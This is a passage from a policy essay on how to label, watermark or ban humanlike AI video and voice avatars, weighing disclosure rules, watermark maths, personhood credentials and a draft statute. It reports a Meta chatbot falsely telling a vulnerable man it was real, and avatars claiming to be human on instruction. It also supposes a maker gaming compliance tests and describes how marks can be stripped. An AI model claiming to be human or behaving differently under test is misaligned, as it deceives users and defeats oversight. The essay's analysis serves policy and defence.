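Tavus has kept Griffin from most of its customers. According to Sina, the company said this was because the qualities that make the model natural to talk to also make people likely to mistake it for a person. Tavus says it is developing a compulsory disclosure feature and working with AI safety organisations, and will release the full model "soon" once it has settled these matters. It has given no date or price. In late November its research page still listed Griffin as a preview.

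The company was more cautious than Seth's essay suggests, and its example shows that a maker can hold back a product while it builds the label. In a comment under Zhang's report in *Science and Technology Daily*, an editor was pleased that the technology did not seem to have got ahead of the rules, but warned that rebuilding trust could be very expensive.

It is hard to judge how much credit Tavus deserves, because EU law would have required disclosure anyway. The design of the feature matters more. Tavus has not said whether the notice will appear once or stay on the screen, whether the avatar will speak it, or whether customers can turn it off for calls outside Europe. A company that wanted only to comply could choose the weakest option in each case.

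### One notice or a lasting mark

Callers can miss a notice at the start of a call because they are talking to someone else in the room or join late, and they can stop thinking about it as the conversation warms up. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of callers take in the notice and 90% of those still have it in mind twenty minutes later. By then, 28% are treating the avatar as a person. A lasting mark can work even if it is fairly weak, because callers have many chances to notice it. If, again for illustration, a caller who missed the notice has only a 20% chance of noticing the mark in any given minute, 89% of such callers will have noticed it after ten minutes.

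Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist, proposed such a mark for voices in 2025. They suggested that every talking AI should pass its speech through a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks of *Doctor Who* their voices. The modulator multiplies the voice by a steady low tone. Multiplying a component of the voice at frequency *g* by a tone at frequency *f* gives two new components, because

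sin *a* × sin *b* = ½ [cos(*a* − *b*) − cos(*a* + *b*)],

so the sound at *g* splits into one at *g* − *f* and one at *g* + *f*. A voice with a pitch of 200 Hz has overtones at 400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on, all multiples of 200. With a tone of 60 Hz, they move to 140, 260, 340 and 460 Hz, which are no longer multiples of the pitch, and listeners hear something metallic.

Schneier and Raghavan suggested marking AI voices with a tone between 30 and 80 Hz, at a strength of at least 20%. The words stay intelligible, the effect takes almost no computing and works in real time, and people already associate it with robots after decades of film and television. Someone who joins a call late hears it at once, and nobody has to remember an earlier disclosure.

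The same effect is easy to undo. If a fifth of the output is modulated voice and the rest is plain, the device has multiplied the voice by 0.8 + 0.2 sin(2π*ft*). Anyone who works out the tone can recover the original voice by dividing by that expression, which never falls below 0.6. The proposal therefore suits businesses that want to be honest or that fear a fine, but it would stop only careless criminals.

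On video, the mark could be a coloured border, a badge beside the face, or a plainly artificial feature such as blue skin. Current Affairs goes furthest, arguing that robots should look and sound like robots. A mark needs to be both visible and audible so that blind and deaf callers can recognise it.

People also learn to ignore what is always there. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues at Brigham Young University scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. The visual response dropped sharply after the second viewing, but it dropped less when the warnings changed appearance. People might soon ignore a border that never changes, as they do cookie banners. An altered voice is harder to ignore because it is part of what the caller is listening to.

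A rule requiring AI to use a robotic voice would make it less comfortable and easy to use for honest users, though the penalty for an AI label was small in studies of comfort. The rule would also have to exempt people who speak through a synthetic voice, by covering only speech whose words an AI has chosen.

### Whether people notice labels and act on them

The best field evidence comes from telephone sales. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial company who received sales calls from a human or a voice bot. Bots that did not say they were machines sold as much as proficient human staff. When the bot said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%, and customers became curt.

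A spoken notice at the start of a call can therefore work very well. These customers heard it and understood it in time to change what they did. The result also explains why disclosure needs to be required by law, since a business that disclosed voluntarily would lose most of its sales to a competitor that didn't.

People are far more likely to miss written notices. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight per cent missed the clause. This is a good reason for the Commission to reject disclosure in the terms and conditions.

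A notice may not undo the effect of a video, even when people read and believe the notice. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky of the University of Bristol showed people deepfake videos in which someone appeared to confess to wrongdoing, after explicitly warning some of them that the video was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence on their judgements of guilt but did not remove it, even among those who said they believed the warning. An avatar's tears may likewise affect viewers who know they are watching an avatar. Hackenburg's team cited similar evidence that labels do little to make AI arguments less persuasive.

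These results are compatible. Disclosure changes decisions that depend on whether the other party is human, such as whether to keep talking, whom to confide in or whether to buy from a stranger. It does much less to weaken the effect of an argument or image that someone has already taken in. Disclosure therefore works well as a remedy for the wrong done to the widower but poorly against mass persuasion.

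The "Big sis Billie" death that Lyon recalls involved a label. Thongbue Wongbandue of New Jersey, whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke, set out in March 2025 to meet Big sis Billie, a Meta chatbot. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reconstructed their exchange from a transcript the family shared.

A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate. The chatbot's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen. The chatbot then repeatedly told the man that it was real and gave him an address. His daughter told Reuters that he would probably not have believed someone was waiting for him if the chatbot had not said it was real.

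Meta had met the standard of a single notice at first contact, but that notice was no longer visible when the conversation became dangerous. A lasting mark would have stayed in view, though it might not have been enough, since the man's wife tried to talk him out of the trip and he went anyway. The more obvious failure was the chatbot's false claim to be human. A rule against such claims would have addressed that directly, and it would not burden honest users.

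Such a rule would also change how avatars behave today. Barrington and colleagues got stock avatars from Tavus and HeyGen to present themselves as human simply by instructing them to. A maker could block that instruction. A fixed reply to the question "Are you a person?" would help most with callers who have begun to wonder whether they are talking to one, and in Griffin-Lite's trial fewer than half had.

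### Hidden watermarks and signed recordings

The machine-readable marks that Article 50 requires work differently from labels, since software has to find them. A simple audio watermark adds a faint pattern to the sound. Let *x* be the size of each sound sample, *w* a secret sequence of +1s and −1s, and α the strength of the mark, so that the marked sample is *x* + α*w*. A detector that knows the sequence multiplies each sample by its *w* and averages the results. In unmarked sound the products cancel out. In marked sound they average α, with random error of about σ/√*N*, where σ is the typical size of a sample and *N* is the number of samples. The mark therefore stands out by

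*z* = α√*N* / σ.

With a mark 1% as strong as the sound, and a threshold of *z* = 6 to keep false alarms to about one in a billion, the detector needs 360,000 samples, or 22.5 seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second. If the call software's compression halves the mark's strength, the time needed quadruples to 90 seconds, longer than any of the calls in Tavus's trial. Modern watermarks are more sophisticated and need less time, but they involve the same trade-off between faintness, speed and reliability.

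Live calls tend to damage watermarks. Call software compresses sound and picture, filters out apparent noise and drops frames when the connection is poor. A fraudster can also play the avatar on one screen and film it with another device. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that an attacker who can make small random changes and check that the quality holds up will eventually erase any watermark without knowing how it works.

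A more practical obstacle is that nobody checks for watermarks. A watermark can protect someone on a video call only if their phone or the call app looks for it during the call and recognises the patterns of every avatar maker. Dennett therefore proposed putting a detector in every device. Without one, a hidden watermark mainly helps investigators afterwards.

Provenance records instead mark what is genuine. In the main standard, from an industry group called C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. The signature covers a short number computed from the file's contents, so a check will reveal any later alteration. From 2028, California will require makers of new cameras and phones sold there to offer a hidden record of this kind.

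A live call has no finished file to sign, and each time the call service recompresses the stream, the data change and the signature no longer matches. The services could sign short segments and re-sign them at every step, if all of them took part. Even then, a signature would show only that a particular camera recorded the video, and that camera might have been filming a screen showing an avatar. Most genuine callers' video is also unsigned at present, so the person answering can infer almost nothing from a missing signature.

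### Showing that one is human

Neely expects the response to Griffin to rely less on people spotting fakes and more on disclosure and cryptographic proof of identity. Proof of personhood requires less information than proof of identity. Steven Adler and colleagues set out the most developed version in a 2024 paper on "personhood credentials". In their proposal, an issuer, such as a government, checks once that someone is a real person and gives them one credential. The person can then prove to websites that they hold a credential without revealing who they are.

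The phone holds a secret number *s*, which the issuer has approved. To use a service, the phone computes

code = *H*(*s*, name of service),

where *H* is a scrambling function that nobody can run backwards. It also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the code comes from some approved secret, without revealing which. The same person always produces the same code at the same service, so the service can enforce one account per person or block someone who cheats. At another service the code is different, and the two services can't tell that they have the same customer.

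In theory this protects privacy well, but the issuer still has to check that nobody enrols twice, and the loss of privacy comes from that check. World, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, does it by scanning people's irises. Authorities in Kenya, Spain and Hong Kong have ordered it to stop collecting the scans. A government could rely on passports or identity cards instead, but the World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. If callers without a credential are ignored, those people will be too, along with anyone who has good reason not to register with a government, perhaps including the frightened nurse who calls a reporter.

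The credential has another weakness on video calls, because it shows that a human approved the call but not who is speaking. Its owner can lend or sell it for use with an avatar. World has announced a feature that compares the face on the call with a picture taken at enrolment, which partly solves this problem but excludes anyone who wants to appear with a different face.

Credentials can still make fraud more expensive. In the earlier cost model, a fraudster using Griffin-Lite made a profit of $6.60 a call. If renting a credential costs $100 and the call service blocks it within 15 calls, the credential adds at least $6.67 to the cost of each call, and the fraud loses money. About half the callers recognise Griffin-Lite, so after 15 calls seven or eight people would have had reason to report it. An extra $100 would not deter someone trying to steal $1 million.

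Nor would credentials trouble the scam compounds much. Their trafficked workers are real people, and their bosses could make them enrol.

Live challenges test the caller during the call. In some, the caller has to do something that face generators handle badly, such as passing a hand in front of the mouth. Candice Gerstner and Hany Farid described a subtler test in 2022, in which the call software changes the colour of the light from the caller's screen and checks whether the face reflects the change. A real face does this automatically, while face-swap software has to calculate the new lighting and render it in time.

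These tests need no identity papers or central register, but they do need a reasonably dark room, a visible face and a body that can follow instructions. People with tremors or paralysis will fail some of them, and the woman who speaks through an avatar would fail nearly all of them. The tests also become less effective as generators improve. A generator that draws the whole body and processes video of the caller, as Griffin does, can learn to raise a hand on request, and nothing prevents a later one from drawing the coloured light.

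### Criminals do not disclose

The main weakness of disclosure is that the people with the worst intentions will ignore it. To see what a label still achieves, suppose that of every 1,000 callers, 800 are people, 180 are avatars run by honest businesses and 20 are avatars run by fraudsters.

| Who marks their avatars | Unmarked callers | AI share of unmarked callers | Fraudulent avatars among unmarked callers |
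|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 20% | 2.0% |
| Honest businesses only | 820 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Honest businesses, plus 15 of the 20 fraudsters whose tools add the mark | 805 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

When only honest businesses label their avatars, an unmarked caller is a person 97.6% of the time, up from 80%, so the widower can again take a human-looking volunteer at face value. The label does not stop the 20 fraudsters, who now make up a slightly larger share of unmarked callers.

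A marking rule might even help fraudsters who ignore it. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that attaching warnings to some false news stories made readers more likely to believe the false stories without warnings, which they called the implied truth effect. If people learn that avatars carry a badge, a fraudster's unmarked avatar becomes more credible. Public advice would have to stress that a badge proves a caller is an AI, but that a caller without one may still be an AI.

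Defenders of disclosure reply that the law can put the duty on the maker, so a fraudster who uses a commercial tool gets the mark whether he wants it or not. Article 50 already moves in this direction. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should build in transparency so that it reaches people whoever the customer is. California's AI Transparency Act, which covers generators with more than a million monthly users, goes further on licensing. A company that licenses its generator must require the customer to keep the hidden marks working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled them.

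This is technically simple on a hosted service. Tavus's computers draw every frame of Griffin's video, including the background, so they could draw the badge into the picture itself, where a customer can't hide it by redesigning the web page. They could put the spoken notice and the altered voice into the audio in the same way. A determined fraudster could crop the badge, filter the voice or run the video through another AI model to clean it up, but each step takes skill, adds delay to a live call and can leave new flaws.

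The reply is much weaker for openly released models. Article 50 applies even to open-source software that the AI Act otherwise exempts, so whoever releases an open avatar in the EU must include the notice. But anyone who downloads the avatar can delete the code that displays the notice. The law firm William Fry points out that the Commission encourages makers of general-purpose models to build marking into the model itself, even where Article 50 doesn't bind them. A mark learned in training is harder to delete than a few lines of code, though further training can gradually remove it.

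The protection from marking commercial avatars therefore depends on how much more convincing they are than avatars anyone can download. No published trial has measured how often AVTR-1, the openly released avatar, passes as human. As long as Griffin and its rivals remain clearly more convincing than anything a fraudster can download, a mark that is hard to remove would make the most convincing tools less useful for fraud.

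## What a prohibition would have to say and whether it could be enforced

Tennessee came closest to enacting what Seth asks for. In December 2025 State Senator Becky Massey filed SB 1493, a bill to ban training an AI to "simulate a human being" in appearance, voice or mannerisms. The text that PPC Land (2026) reproduces made this a Class A felony, the same category as second-degree murder in Tennessee. Another clause covered any AI so like a person that a user would feel able to make friends with it. The legislature replaced nearly all of the bill's text. According to FastDemocracy (2026), a site that tracks legislation, the act the governor signed on 22 May 2026 only orders a study of AI, due by 31 January 2027.

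Tennessee's original AI bill punished training whether or not anyone was deceived. It put the whole burden on developers, even when a customer used the product to cheat. It also did not specify how good a simulation had to be to count, so it covered the ordinary behaviour of every major chatbot, according to National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026). A better ban would have to specify which act it forbids, whom it binds and how good a simulation must be to fall under it.

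### Which act, and whose

| Forbidden act | Who must obey | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Laboratories, studios, researchers | Nobody can leak a model that doesn't exist | Punishes people who have deceived nobody |
| Publishing a copy for others to run | Whoever posts the model | Nobody can recall it afterwards | Also blocks open research |
| Selling access | Companies such as Tavus | Officials can find the seller, who can cut off a customer | Doesn't reach private copies |
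| Deceiving someone | The avatar's operator | Targets the wrong itself | The operator may be anonymous and abroad |

Punishing only people who use avatars to deceive deters them poorly, though it sounds like the fairest rule. In the earlier cost model, a fraudster using Griffin-Lite made $6.60 a call, or $66,000 from 10,000 calls. If police catch one such fraudster in a hundred, the penalty must exceed $6.6 million to outweigh the gain. A company that would earn the same $66,000 by selling undisclosed avatars has a known address, and if officials have an even chance of catching it, a penalty above $132,000 is enough.

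A maker can fairly reply that it doesn't know what its customers do. National Law Review argues that developers rarely control how others adapt a model once it is on the market. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a bill on digital copies of real people, addresses this by setting different conditions for each party's liability. Someone who makes an unauthorised replica available to the public is liable if they know it is unauthorised or wilfully avoid finding out. A site that hosts users' uploads becomes liable only after a formal notice or a court order. The maker of a tool is liable if the tool is primarily designed to copy specific people without permission, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. Tavus would meet none of these three conditions for toolmakers unless it advertised Griffin for copying people who hadn't agreed.

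Those conditions make sense for harms that depend on how a customer uses a general tool, but less sense for a feature of the tool itself, because a company always knows whether it built in a mark. A law can therefore hold a supplier strictly liable for the product and make its liability for customers' conduct depend on what it knew.

### A legal pass rate

The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law against publishing intimate images without consent, already covers computer-made images that a reasonable person would find "indistinguishable" from authentic ones. A jury can apply that standard to a picture by looking at it. But an avatar's performance varies with the caller, the script and the length of the call, so a jury that watched one conversation would learn little about its other calls.

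A statute would need numbers. It might forbid supplying any avatar whose pass rate comes within ten points of the rate for real people, on a ten-minute video call with adult judges who expect to meet a person. If the judges accepted real people 87% of the time, the figure from the English voice recordings, Griffin-Lite's 48% would leave a gap of 39 points, though it scored that on a much shorter call. This ban would therefore permit the product that prompted Seth's essay.

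A maker could keep an avatar legal by holding its pass rate at 76%, and an occasional frozen eyebrow or slow reply would be enough to do that. In the cost model, a fraudster would earn $12.20 a call with this avatar, compared with $14.40 with a perfect one. Fraud breaks even at a pass rate of 15%, but a limit that low would prohibit even the 1960s chatbot ELIZA if it also applied to typed conversation.

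A maker could also pass by chance. Suppose an avatar truly falls eight points short of real people, which is close enough to break the law. A trial with 190 judges in each group would still show a legal gap of ten points or more about 30% of the time. A company that could run three trials and submit the best would get a legal result about two times in three. It could also tune the avatar to behave stiffly whenever it recognised test conditions, just as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cut emissions during tests. The state would therefore have to run the trials itself, on the version that customers use.

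That version keeps changing. In the typed Turing test, instructions to play a character doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without any change to the model. An avatar company's customers write such instructions every day, and many also choose the face, the voice and the language model. The company's own updates can matter even more, as they did with Griffin. Tavus plans a wider release of a model more powerful than Griffin-Lite.

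An avatar could become illegal without changing, because the standard also depends on how often callers accept real people. Suppose callers accept real people 87% of the time and an avatar 70% of the time, a gap of 17 points. If a widely reported fraud then makes them warier and the rates fall to 65% and 58%, the gap shrinks to seven points and the maker is breaking the law.

The objection underlying these difficulties is that today's avatars differ from Griffin only in degree. Most of the steps between them, such as a well-timed nod or a pause while someone thinks, make the avatar better to talk to. No single improvement turns an acceptable product into a fake person, so a legal limit somewhere on this scale would be arbitrary, and it would reward makers for adding faults. This is a good argument against a pass rate, but it doesn't apply to a rule that ignores realism altogether.

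### A required sign

American law lets anyone print a colour picture of a banknote if it is one-sided and either less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the size of the real note. The printer must also destroy the plates or files after the last use. Officials can check the size with a ruler, so they don't have to find out how many shopkeepers the picture would fool.

The same approach would require avatars to carry a built-in sign that they are artificial, whatever their quality. *human looking robots are a bad idea*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a robot's nature should be obvious even to people who haven't asked and haven't spotted a mark on its neck. Its author admits not knowing where to draw the line. A legal standard of "obvious" would have the same defect as "indistinguishable", because somebody would have to test it on people. A legislature would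 do better to name the sign, such as a coloured border and the altered voice that Schneier and Raghavan proposed, and let the regulator replace it if people stop noticing it.

A rating system would be milder than a prohibition. Sexton (2025), in *AI Passed the Turing Test. What Does That Mean?*, suggests rating humanlike chatbots by maturity, as the industry does with video games, and offers a sample scorecard that experts would need to revise. Each topic gets up to three points, multiplied by a weight. The weight is three for sexual content and one for realism, so a chatbot with the highest score for realism and zero for everything else would total three points and be rated suitable for everyone. A rating may help a parent choose an app, but someone who receives a call from an avatar doesn't see the app's rating.

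### A model rule and four cases

A short rule based on a required sign might read:

1. Anyone who supplies a system that talks with people live through a face or figure, realistic or drawn, must build in the official sign that it is artificial. People must be able to see and hear the sign throughout the call. Only the person talking to the system may turn it off.
2. Clause 1 does not apply while a human being composes each remark that the figure speaks.
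3. Nobody may remove the sign, use a system without it on someone who has not agreed to that, or let the system claim to be human.
4. Anyone who publishes a system for others to run must make the sign part of what the model itself generates.
5. A supplier who leaves out the sign is liable for the harm that follows, without proof of fault. A supplier who included it is liable for a customer's misuse only after learning of it, or avoiding learning of it, and failing to cut the customer off.
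6. A regulator may license named operators to depart from clauses 1 and 3 for research, fraud drills, criminal investigations and dementia care. The licence must limit whom they call and require a record of each call.

This rule forbids avatars that pass as human in live use, but permits lifelike ones that carry a sign that they are AI. It does not cover copying a particular person, which falls under likeness laws. The first clause lets a lonely man switch off his AI companion's reminders that it is not human. Fraudsters could persuade their victims to do the same, so the switch should be in the viewer's own settings, with a plain statement of what it does.

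A doctor in Lyon speaks French on a video call, and software translates her words into Vietnamese, speaks them in her voice and redraws her lips to match. She composes each remark, so clause 2 exempts her. She would lose the exemption if the software drafted answers for her to approve with a click, because approving forty drafts an hour is closer to supervising an avatar than to speaking. But for a patient who can barely move, choosing between drafts may be the only way to speak, so the regulator would need to treat such aids separately.

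An avatar of an invented saleswoman that calls shopkeepers to sell card readers must show the sign throughout the call and can't claim to be human, but it may be as charming and lifelike as the company likes. If the avatar company sells a premium plan without the sign, it breaks clause 1 even if no shopkeeper is misled. A customer who crops out the border breaks clause 3, and the company must cut that customer off when it finds out.

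A film studio's tool for making digital doubles generates finished shots and doesn't hold conversations, so the rule doesn't apply to it. If the studio adapts the tool so that an actor can improvise with a digital partner on set, the actor can agree to waive the sign. The studio would need to add the sign before selling the live version to others. An actor whose face the studio copies has a separate claim under likeness law, the subject of the NO FAKES Act.

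In the hardest case, a developer publishes an avatar model with the sign trained into it, and a criminal retrains the model until the sign disappears, then uses it to defraud pensioners on video calls. The criminal has broken both clause 3 and the law on fraud, but the developer is not liable because they complied. The prohibition protects the pensioners only to the extent that the retraining takes time and skill.

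Open avatars also raise a drafting problem. A criminal can assemble a relay from a speech recogniser, a language model, a voice and a face model, all from different publishers, none of whom released an avatar that talks with people. Clause 4 would have to apply to the face model, the only part that draws the figure. But the woman who speaks through an avatar after a stroke might use the same face model, and she shouldn't have to carry the sign. If the publisher includes a switch so that she can turn the sign off, the criminal will use it too.

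### How similar prohibitions have fared

Currency law is the oldest of the precedents. In the United States, making or passing counterfeit money with intent to defraud carries up to 20 years in prison. Enforcement works well compared with most crimes. In 2024 the European Central Bank counted about 18 counterfeits for every million genuine euro notes in circulation. The threat of prison is only part of the reason, since notes are hard to copy, shops and banks check them, and copier makers help prevent copying. Members of a 1929 Geneva convention also commit to punishing the forging of foreign money as they would the forging of their own.

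Governments had a reason to cooperate on the 1929 convention against counterfeiting because each had a currency to protect. A country that hosts an avatar company has less reason to protect callers abroad. The convention therefore seems a better model for police cooperation against fraud than for a worldwide ban on a product.

The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, set a closer precedent for synthetic voices in February 2024, when it ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law. Automated calls that use one therefore need the recipient's prior consent. The ruling covers AI-generated voices however realistic they sound. It applies to calls that a business places, so it wouldn't have covered the widower, who called the charity himself.

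The FCC made its ruling after thousands of New Hampshire voters got calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A magician told NBC News that he had made the recording with a commercial voice service in under twenty minutes for a dollar. The calls predated the ruling, so the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind them, $6 million for disguising the number they came from. Kramer said he would not pay, and in 2025 a jury acquitted him of the state's criminal charges. The phone company that carried the calls settled for $1 million.

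The authorities collected money most easily from a business that could lose its licence, which is a reason for a prohibition to bind suppliers. The FCC's ruling is less secure than it looks, because the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that trial judges need not accept the agency's reading of the 1991 law. The ruling also did not end unwanted calls. YouMail, a company that blocks them, estimated that Americans received about 53 billion robocalls in 2024, slightly fewer than in 2023, though many of those were legal reminders and notices.

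Legislators have been most active on digital replicas. *Is This Real?* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes states adding civil and criminal liability for AI copies of people to the older right of publicity, which protects against commercial use of someone's name, face or voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 also lets people sue anyone who distributes technology whose main purpose is producing a person's likeness without authorisation, according to the law firm Orrick.

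| Proposal | What it would forbid | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act, United States | Publishing unauthorised replicas, and tools mainly designed to make them | Passed by a Senate committee in June 2026 |
| Danish likeness bill | Sharing lifelike imitations of people without consent | Before parliament, October 2026 |
| Digital twin bill, United Kingdom | Creating a digital twin without explicit consent | An MP's proposal, September 2026 |

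The Danish bill would also require platforms to remove illegal deepfakes quickly. According to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026), Culture Minister Zenia Stampe hopes it will take effect around the turn of the year. The British proposal is the broadest of the three. Onwurah's *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* defines a twin widely enough to include the profiles platforms build to predict a person's behaviour. Onwurah, an MP, introduced it under a procedure that gives backbenchers ten minutes to make a case and seldom produces a law. In the United States, Galindo's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (2026) reports that the head of the talent agency CAA was still pressing for a vote on 21 November.

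All three proposals protect identifiable people, so they don't cover invented faces like the many that avatar companies offer. The American bill covers only a likeness that is "readily identifiable" as that of a real person, living or dead. PYMNTS's *Senate Judiciary Committee Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) reports that the committee narrowed liability for a chance resemblance to someone who isn't famous.

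The bill is also poorly suited to live calls. Under its main remedy, platforms would remove a replica and block later uploads with the same digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file. That works for a recorded clip, but a live avatar never produces the same file twice. It is also doubtful whether a private call to one accountant makes a replica available "to the public".

The bill would give heirs control over avatars of the dead for ten years after the death, renewable up to a limit of 70 years if they keep using the likeness publicly. It doesn't require the person to have agreed while alive. An exhibit of a Holocaust survivor's testimony could rely on an exception for documentary and historical portrayals, but not if the generated answers gave the false impression that the survivor had recorded them.

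### Free expression

Free-speech objections to a ban have a basis in American law. An avatar's words are usually somebody's speech, and the law protects anonymous and even false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected expression, so a ban on publishing an open avatar model might have to meet the same demanding standard as a ban on a book. Courts have not settled whether a model's learned weights count as expression.

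Satire is the other weak point. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI content about elections, in a case brought by the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris. The judge had earlier found that the label the law required would have filled the screen of that video. Even so, two Democrats in Congress reintroduced a bill in July 2026 to ban deceptive AI campaign advertising (IANS, *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads*, 2026). Denmark exempts satire and leaves courts to decide what qualifies. Stampe, whose photograph somebody had turned into a speaking video, found the video intrusive even with a satire label.

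Heavy penalties can silence lawful speech even if no court rules against it. Under the NO FAKES Act, platforms could face penalties of up to $750,000 for each unauthorised work. NetChoice, a technology trade group, warns that platforms will remove lawful posts to be safe, PYMNTS reports. The bill lets users contest removals. The sponsors added this procedure to protect free speech, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office. NetChoice thinks users could still find it burdensome to get lawful posts restored. The sponsors also want the bill to override future state laws on replicas, so states could not go further.

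A rule about the form of live calls is easier to defend than a rule about their content. In *Alvarez*, the justices distinguished lying itself from lying to obtain money or other benefits. A closer precedent is *Time* magazine's challenge to the rules on printing pictures of banknotes. In 1984 the Supreme Court struck down the part that allowed such pictures only for approved purposes, but upheld the limits on size and colour. Like those limits, the model rule's sign applies whatever the speaker wants to say. A small border would also not spoil satire.

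Compulsory labels still count as a burden on speech. MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) reports that the California governor signed the law over advertisers' objection that it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech". American courts generally accept requirements to disclose plain facts in commerce, so a required label on a sales avatar should survive a legal challenge. A volunteer who runs a political avatar would have a stronger case against having to label it.

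Rules about what an AI may say are riskier still. Australia has proposed to ban chatbots that try to create emotional intimacy, and critics call the plan "Orwellian" censorship, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*. An official would have to judge when warmth becomes intimacy, which is even harder than judging when an avatar becomes indistinguishable from a real person.

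### Open models, foreign makers and criminals

The practical objection to a ban is that only people who obey it would lose access to avatars. AVTR-1, a listening avatar, already runs on a gaming computer, and anybody can copy it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. Some needed as few as 20 photographs of the target. If avatars follow the same path, criminals won't need a commercial provider such as Tavus, and foreign companies can sell to customers that law-abiding domestic firms must refuse. Location restrictions stop few professional criminals, and scam compounds already use software that hides where they are to reach ChatGPT.

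A 1998 American copyright law forbids tools made mainly for breaking digital locks, using three tests that the NO FAKES Act closely follows. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order barring a hackers' magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, but the program had already spread and copies stayed easy to find.

Defenders of a ban reply that most wrongdoers use the easiest tool available, so removing ready-made services still helps. Police have tried something similar with "booters", websites that knock other sites offline for a small fee. In a 2019 study of five years of such attacks, Ben Collier and colleagues at Cambridge found that attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks after the FBI seized a group of booter sites and made arrests in December 2018, and that the market never fully returned to its earlier structure. Most booter customers lacked the skill to attack a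 site themselves, much like small-time fraudsters who would rent an avatar but couldn't retrain one.

Drug markets on the dark web recovered faster. David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni reported in 2017 that trade had returned to its former level within a couple of months of a large police operation against them in 2014. Buyers and sellers moved to markets that the police had missed. Together, the studies suggest that closing services works for only weeks or months, and that police have to keep doing it.

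Avatar companies are easier to govern than either. They have investors, offices and customers who want invoices, so most would comply with a clear rule without a raid. A foreign seller also needs payment processors and app stores, which domestic law can reach. So the delay might last longer than it did for booters, though neither study tested a rule of this kind.

How much the delay helps depends on how good the criminals' alternatives are. In the cost model, a fraudster who lost access to Griffin-Lite and switched to an avatar as weak as Tavus's older system would lose money on small thefts and give them up. Those thefts would become profitable again once a free avatar passed as a real person more than 15% of the time. A $1 million theft would be profitable in every case, because the thief could afford to hire a human caller or an engineer to remove the sign.

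That gives a lawmaker a reason to act early and keep measuring the rule's effect. A regulator could test open avatars each year on the kind of callers fraudsters choose, to learn how well the rule still protected people from criminals. The rule would remain a modest inconvenience to honest users, mainly because of a border on the screen and a slightly metallic voice.
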